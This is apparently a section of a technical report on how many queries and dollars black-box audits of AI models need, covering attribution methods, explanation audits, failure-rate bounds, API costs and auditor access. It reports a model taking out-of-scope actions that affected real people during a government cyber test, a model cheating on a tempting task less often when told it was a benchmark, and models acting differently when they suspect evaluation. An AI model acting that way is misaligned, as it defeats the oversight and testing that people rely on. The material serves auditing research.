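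ReAGent did barely better than random scores, but Huang and Chan limited it to two probes of 32 steps each to reduce computation, so a longer run might do better. ReAGent is the only perturbation method here that an API customer could use, and only if the API returns probabilities. Value Zeroing needs access to the model's internals, so its results are weak evidence about black-box probing.

Tests that remove tokens may favor methods that also work by removing tokens. Huang and Chan note that if the test measured the change in probability, no method should in theory beat Value Zeroing, because it measures nearly the same thing. They counted label changes instead, which weakens this advantage. Even the theoretical argument applies best to removing one token, since a ranking based on single removals can miss the combined effect of removing several. The comparison by Shilpika and colleagues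 has a similar weakness, because their deletion test replaced tokens, as their method does. Their method usually matched or beat five others, including LIME and input × gradient, but they used only seven prompts.

A poorly designed test can favor random scores. An earlier test kept each token in the prompt with a probability equal to its score, so methods with higher average scores kept more of the text. For film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and saliency kept 21. On the test of whether the kept words preserve the model's output, random scores got 0.132 and saliency 0.087, where higher is better. Huang and Chan corrected this by rescaling the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. On the corrected version for Llama-3.1-70B, saliency got 0.603, Value Zeroing 0.593 and random scores 0.510. On the companion test, which removes important words, saliency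 got 0.385, Value Zeroing 0.378 and random scores 0.377. Neither result justifies the extra computation that Value Zeroing requires.

### Checking a gradient with a few perturbations

A prober with access to the weights can compute the gradient first and then use perturbations to test it. Madsen and colleagues call an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effect of a change to within a chosen tolerance and the model's training covered that kind of change. The first condition is easy to check. For the lender with income bands, the gradient at 0.34 predicts no change in the output if income rises by 0.25, but one more query shows that the output rises by 0.2. If the prediction fails for changes the prober cares about, she needs larger perturbations, however precisely she has computed the gradient.

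Suh and colleagues combine sampled gradients and sampled differences in a weighted average. Earlier versions of this idea gave more weight to whichever estimate varied less. Near a jump, this favors the wrong estimate, because the gradients are all zero and so don't vary. Suh and colleagues add a limit on how far the combined estimate may depart from the one based on differences, which keeps the weight on the gradients low near jumps and high where the function is smooth.

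## How many queries does an audit of a large model need?

An auditor has to judge a whole system, not its behavior on one input, and its provider has an interest in the result. Some providers explain each decision, as regulation such as the EU's AI Act can require. The auditor then has to check whether those explanations are true before relying on them.

### Checking the provider's explanations

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) treats an explanation as a region around the input and a simple classifier that should match the model inside that region. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refuses everyone with an income below $30,000 and debts above $10,000. The explanation's local loss is the share of real applicants in that region for whom the model's decision differs from the one the explanation predicts. The auditor picks a threshold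 $\gamma$, such as 0.1, and wants to know what share of all explanations have a local loss of at least $\gamma$.

This auditor receives $n$ randomly drawn cases with their decisions and explanations, as a consumer group would if its members pooled their letters from the bank. Because she cannot choose inputs, she can test an explanation only with other cases that happen to fall into its region. The locality $\lambda$ is the share of all cases that fall into the smallest region. If $\lambda$ is one in a million, she has to collect about a million cases for each one that falls there.

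Combining weak evidence from many regions doesn't solve the problem. One bank's explanations might all be wrong for 10 percent of their region, while at another bank half the explanations are perfect and half are wrong for 20 percent. With one test case per region, the auditor finds errors 10 percent of the time at both banks. The auditor needs regions with two test cases to tell the banks apart, since both cases contradict the explanation 1 percent of the time at the first bank and 2 percent at the second. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct models for which even larger groups of cases from the same region give the auditor no information.

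They prove that for any auditing method there is a model, with explanations of locality $\lambda$, for which the estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if

$$n \le \frac{1}{2592\,\lambda^{1-8\epsilon}}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the larger of two small tolerances, $\epsilon_1$ for the threshold $\gamma$ and $\epsilon_2$ for the estimated share. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the bound grows almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$. They also give a method that uses half of the cases to test the explanations of the other half. Apart from logarithmic factors, it succeeds with on the order of

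$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2}$$

cases, which also grows with $1/\lambda$.

A simple example shows how small $\lambda$ can be. The data lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, with almost equal radii. The model outputs "yes" on the inner and outer spheres and "no" on the middle one. Suppose a linear explanation of a point on the outer sphere applies inside a ball around that point. Then either the explanation errs on at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of all the data, which is less than a billionth when $d = 20$.

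Putting this value into the lower bound, with $\epsilon = 0.01$, gives about 84,000 cases for 20 dimensions and $10^{40}$ for 100. The known method needs about $10^{15}$ cases for 20 dimensions if $\gamma = 0.1$, so the true requirement there is very uncertain. At 100 dimensions, the audit is infeasible by either formula. However, the lower bound applies to the worst model with that locality, not to the three spheres themselves. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect image explanations to have tiny regions too, because a map of important pixels rarely applies to any other natural photograph, but they did not measure this.

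A low local loss isn't enough to make an explanation trustworthy. The bank's rule about income and debt could closely match the model's decisions even if the model relied instead on postcodes that correlate with both.

### When the auditor can choose the inputs

A regulator who can send her own inputs doesn't have to wait for cases to fall into a region. She can draw random inputs from the region, query the model on each, and count how often the explanation is wrong. As with the average estimated earlier, about 740 queries are enough to estimate one explanation's error to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, however many inputs the model has.

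The calculation assumes that the provider has stated the region and the simple classifier precisely, but many explanation methods leave at least one of them unclear. A gradient explanation doesn't specify the radius of its ball, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg note that Shapley values come with neither a clear region nor a clear local classifier. The auditor must also draw her queries independently from the right distribution. For the three spheres, she can generate data on the parts of the spheres inside the ball. For photographs, nobody has a formula for realistic pictures within a given distance of another picture, and uniform noise would test the explanation on images that never occur. Finally, the model has to answer her queries the same way it answers anyone else's.

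To estimate the share of explanations that are bad, an auditor could check 738 of them, chosen at random. At 738 queries each, that takes about 545,000 queries. Up to 5 percent of the checks may be off by more than 0.05, which could distort the estimate. Using 1,520 queries per explanation lowers the 5 percent limit to 0.1 percent and raises the total to about 1.1 million queries.

### Searching for a region

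If the provider names no region, the auditor can look for one. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) searches for the largest cube around an input in which an explanation stays accurate. The explanation's fidelity, which is 1 minus the gap between the model's output and the explanation's prediction, must stay above a threshold such as 0.75 everywhere in the cube.

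The procedure tests a cube with up to $Q$ queries. If every query meets the threshold, it tries a cube twice as wide. If one fails, it tries a width halfway between the last cube that passed and the one that failed. The tests covered ten cubes per explanation, so a budget of 1,000 queries per cube means at most 10,000 per explanation. The simplest version draws the queries uniformly. A more elaborate one starts from several random points, keeps the half around which fidelity is lowest, and concentrates further queries there.

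If a share $F$ of the cube violates the threshold, $Q$ uniform queries all miss it with a probability of at most

$$e^{-QF}.$$

With 1,000 queries, an audit misses a violation covering 1 percent of the cube about once in 22,000 attempts, and one covering 0.01 percent 90 percent of the time. The auditor doesn't know $F$. Dhurandhar and colleagues propose estimating it from the sampled fidelities, but a narrow fault that no query has hit doesn't affect those fidelities. The certificate therefore describes how common violations are, which is weaker than the worst-case guarantees of the Lipschitz grid.

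In the paper's main synthetic test, the model's output near the origin is the sum of its inputs and the explanation predicts 0.75 times that sum, so fidelity falls below 0.75 once the sum exceeds 1 in absolute value. The correct cube extends $1/d$ from the center in each direction, where $d$ is the number of inputs, so with 10,000 inputs it extends 0.0001. The three versions of the procedure reported values between 0.00005 and 0.00009.

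These results are surprisingly good. In a cube ten times too wide, each input runs from −0.001 to 0.001, and a violation still occurs only when the sum's absolute value exceeds 1. The sum of 10,000 independent uniform draws has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so a violation would be about 17 standard deviations from zero. By this calculation, uniform sampling should approve the oversized cube practically every time. The reported accuracy may therefore depend on how the software draws its points, and is weak evidence that the procedure works in high dimensions.

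If the auditor knows the model's Lipschitz constant $L$, she can certify a smaller region without searching. An explanation with slopes $\alpha$ that is exact at the center stays within an error of $\theta$ up to a distance of at least

$$\frac{\theta}{\|\alpha\| + L}.$$

With $\theta = 0.25$, $\|\alpha\| = 1$ and $L = 1.5$, the distance is 0.1.

Trust regions can also save queries, because one explanation can apply to every input inside its region. Dhurandhar and colleagues explained every application in a credit data set with 23 features, using less than 20 percent of the queries needed to run LIME on each one. The reused explanations met the fidelity threshold with high probability.

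### Bounding the rate of rare failures

Many audits ask a simpler question, namely how often the model does something unacceptable. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ trials without a failure, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below $3/n$. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and ruling out the same rate takes about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failures.

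These counts don't depend on how complicated the model is, but they apply only to the distribution of prompts that the auditor tested. The auditor also learns little about individual inputs, because a model can fail every time on one prompt in 20,000 and still pass the audit.

Small tests can reliably detect only frequent failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. If the runs were independent, the true rate in that setting was probably between 11 and 35 percent. If the true rate had been 1 percent, a test of 43 runs would have missed the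 behavior about two thirds of the time.

### What the queries cost

For example, an auditor might test a language model that reads loan applications and answers "approve" or "refuse". The auditor selects 100 applications of 50 sentences and 1,500 words each. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives 0.75 words per token as a rough average for English, so each application is about 2,000 tokens long. We assume each answer takes 300 tokens, mostly reasoning before the verdict, and that the provider charges for all of them.

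To score each sentence by removing it, she sends the original and 50 shortened versions 200 times each, which gives every score a standard error of at most 0.05. That is 51 × 200 = 10,200 calls per application and 1.02 million calls in total, using 2.04 billion input tokens and 306 million output tokens.

Anthropic lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so the audit costs $16,320 for input plus $12,240 for output, or $28,560. The cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 costs $2 and $10 if the customer submits requests in batches and can wait for the answers, so the same audit costs $7,140.

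The next table compares this with other audits of the same model. For rows with random masks, we assume that half of each application is missing on average.

| What the auditor wants to know | Calls | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5, batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $840 | $210 |
| Sentence scores from random half masks, 100 applications | 45,000 | $900 | $225 |
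| Interactions between sentences by *ProxySPEX*, 100 applications | 225,800 | $4,516 | $1,129 |
| Sentence scores from single removals, 100 applications | 1.02 million | $28,560 | $7,140 |
| The answer to every possible mask, one application | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | $22.5 trillion | $5.6 trillion |

Even a small organization can afford to estimate averages and failure rates. The last row costs trillions of dollars even though it counts only one query per mask, which is too few to average out the randomness in the answers. An auditor who needs to know the response to every combination of missing sentences needs a method other than querying the model.

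Repeating identical prompts can cost much less than these figures. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for text that the server has recently processed and stored. If this discount applied to all but the first of the 200 repeats, the input for the single removals would cost about $500 instead of $16,320. The output would still cost $12,240.

Tests of agents, which work through a task in many steps, cost more per trial. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session with an older model, Opus 5, costs $0.705. At that price, 30,000 sessions would cost $21,150, which is still modest, but they would take more than three years if the auditor ran them one after another. The auditor would also have to check what the agent did in each session.

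### Providers who adapt to the audit

All these counts assume that the provider doesn't change the model in response to the audit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a provider who may replace the model after the audit. The new model must give the same answers to the auditor's queries, because otherwise the auditor could detect the change by repeating them.

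The auditor wants to know the difference in approval rates between two groups of people. If the provider's models can reproduce any pattern of decisions, the range of differences that remain possible after the audit has a width of

$$2 - a - b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the shares of the two groups that she has queried. After she has queried 10 percent of each group, the width is 1.8, out of a maximum of 2, because the provider can still choose the decisions for everyone else freely. To reduce it to 0.1, she would have to query 95 percent of everyone. The formula doesn't depend on which people she picks, so no adaptive strategy beats a random sample with the same number from each group.

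Real providers have less freedom than this, since a model that refused everyone outside the audit would be useless. Godinot and colleagues therefore prove a similar result for models that can match any answers on a moderately large set of inputs while remaining accurate elsewhere. They argue that large modern models can do this.

The experiments used four kinds of models, with 500 settings in total, on records of students, criminal defendants and census respondents. Each audit covered 10 percent of the records. Linear models allowed little manipulation on the two larger data sets. The range of possible differences was wider for models that could fit random labels more easily, and it was close to 2 for the most flexible models on the student and census data. The effect was weaker on the defendant data. The largest data set had only 22,268 records and none of the models was a language model,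 so extending the results to large models relies on the theory.

Godinot and colleagues also cite a bound by Yan and Zhang, under which a random audit that withstands such manipulation needs on the order of

$$\frac{\ln |H|}{\epsilon^2}$$

queries, where $|H|$ is the number of models the provider could switch to. For 1,000 possible models and a tolerance of 0.05, this is about 2,800 queries. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has $2^{16,000,000,000}$ possible settings, which gives 4.4 trillion queries. This is only an upper bound, and most of those settings are useless as models, but it shows how much an auditor gains if the provider has to commit to a short list of models in advance.

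The provider can keep the audited answers unchanged only if it knows which queries came from the auditor. She can make this harder by using ordinary accounts, realistic prompts and unannounced repeats. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar approach to detecting providers who secretly serve a cheaper or altered model. The test avoids query patterns that would identify the auditor, so a provider cannot easily route her questions to the genuine model. It compares the API's answers with those of an authentic copy running on her own computer, so it works only for models whose weights she has.

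### Rate limits and silent updates

Providers also limit how fast customers can send queries. For Anthropic's Fable models, *Rate limits* lists a maximum of 4,000 requests and 500,000 input tokens per minute in the lowest standard tier. Under that token limit, the 1.02 million calls for the single removals would take 68 hours. In the highest standard tier, which allows 4 million input tokens per minute, they would take about eight and a half hours.

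The spending caps are a tighter constraint. Customers on the lowest tier can spend $500 a month, so a $28,560 audit would take them almost five years. On the next tier, which has a $1,000 cap, it would take more than two years. Customers on the highest tier can spend $200,000 a month and could finish the audit in a day. An auditor can request higher limits, but she has to contact the company she is auditing to do so.

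An exhaustive audit would remain impractical under any likely increase in the request rate. At 13,000 requests per minute, the highest rate listed, trying all masks of a single application would take about 165,000 years.

The longer an audit lasts, the more likely the model is to change during it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that customers have no practical way to verify that the model behind an endpoint's fixed version name stays the same. Some changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that faults in Anthropic's servers in 2025 went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, degraded the answers to 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

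An update to the model halfway through an audit can look like an effect of the input. If the auditor tests the first 25 sentences in March and the other 25 in April, and the model becomes stricter in between, the later sentences will look important. Sending the prompts in random order spreads the change over all the sentences and turns it into extra noise.

She can also monitor the model for changes. Chauvin and colleagues use prompts for which two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely first word of the answer. At a very low temperature, a tiny change in the model's scores makes one token much more likely than the other. For example, if two tokens are tied at a temperature of 0.01 and the score of one rises by 0.05, its probability rises from 50 to 99.3 percent, and ten calls are usually enough to notice the change.

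To find such prompts, their method sends each random input three times and keeps the inputs that produce different answers. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial APIs they tried. In tests on small, deliberate changes to models, the method matched those that use token probabilities and cost a thirtieth as much as the next-best method that uses only text. They also applied it to 131 live endpoints.

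The method depends on a temperature setting that some leading APIs no longer offer. At a fixed temperature of 1, the same change in score moves the probability from 50 to 51.2 percent. Detecting that shift 80 percent of the time takes about 12,600 calls, even if the auditor knows the original probability exactly. Token probabilities would help, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found that only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned them.

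Some prompts don't reach the intended model. Anthropic routes many Fable 5.2 queries about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models when its safeguards flag them, although API customers have to configure this fallback themselves. If removing one sentence from a prompt stops the safeguard from triggering, the two answers come from different models. An auditor who doesn't record which model answered may attribute the whole difference to the sentence.

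### Models that suspect a test

A more serious problem is that the model may behave differently when it recognizes an audit. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of its tests before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

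A test by an outside blogger shows how much this might matter. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs of a task built to tempt it. When the blogger added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior, the rate fell to 7 percent. For the earlier Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The blogger calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single artificial task.

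More queries cannot correct for such a change in behavior. Suppose the auditor sees no failure in 30,000 trials, but the model suspected a test in 96 percent of them and behaved well for that reason. Only the other 1,200 trials show how it acts when it suspects nothing, and they rule out failure rates above 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 10,000. Restoring the original bound would take 750,000 trials. The real loss may be smaller, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is. But the auditor often can't tell from the outside which trials to discard.

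Perturbation methods may make the problem worse. A loan application with half its sentences missing looks artificial. If the model keeps any record of earlier calls, 200 slightly different copies of the same application also look artificial. Replacing sentences with plausible alternatives instead of deleting them makes the prompts less conspicuous.

Reading a model's internal activations is one way to detect a suspicion of being tested that the model's text doesn't mention. In Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2, investigators with such tools found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports this figure from the model's system card and objects that Anthropic hardly estimated how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without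 that estimate, an outside auditor cannot adjust her own failure rates to account for the awareness.

### What access auditors have, and whether they need more

In late 2026, an outside auditor without a special agreement has the same access as any customer. She can send prompts and read answers within the rate limits and with the safeguards on, but she often cannot see token probabilities or control the temperature. Researchers in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply to Anthropic's verification programs for adjusted safeguards.

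Government testers get more access. AISI tests models before release, and it ran the Mythos 5 evaluation with the cyber safeguards off. AISI describes its work as a partnership with industry and states that it is not seeking to mandate requirements (*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). This access depends on the developers' cooperation, and it doesn't extend to a consumer group that wants to check loan decisions.

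Several of the results above support giving auditors more than black-box access. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that people who see only decisions and explanations can never verify the explanations of complex models, and that the only way forward is an outside auditor with greater access. Godinot and colleagues likewise hope to show that regulators need more than black-box access. With the weights, an auditor can keep the model fixed, run it without rate limits, compute gradients directly and look for signs that it is treating its input as a possible test. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, examines how today's methods of pre-release auditing could stop working as models become more capable. If the text a model produces becomes less reliable as evidence, auditors will have a stronger case for access to its internals.

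The main arguments against disclosing a model's internals concern trade secrets and security. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect stiff resistance to full disclosure when a model is valuable intellectual property. Each additional copy of the weights is also another target for thieves, and outside testers are not always more careful than developers. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by AISI, describes how the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the Mythos 5 incident to tighten its monitoring and its controls on internet access. But the harm came from a model acting on the internet during a test, not from leaked weights, so the incident supports stricter rules for testing more than withholding internals.

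Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a large network remains infeasible even with access to the weights, and a provider could still deploy a different model after the audit. The auditor would need to confirm that the deployed model is the one she examined, for example by sending unannounced queries and comparing the answers with those from her own copy.

Some of the largest reductions in queries don't require the developer to disclose any weights. For a model that answers without hidden reasoning, returning the probability of "approve" instead of the word would cut the single-removal audit from 1.02 million calls to 5,100, assuming the noise level researchers have measured for token probabilities. A guaranteed fixed version would remove the risk of silent updates, and letting auditors set the temperature would make any violation easy to detect. For questions about the model's internals,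 a developer could let auditors run their own tools on its servers without copying the weights. This protects the weights better than handing them over, but the auditor has to trust that the developer has loaded the right model.
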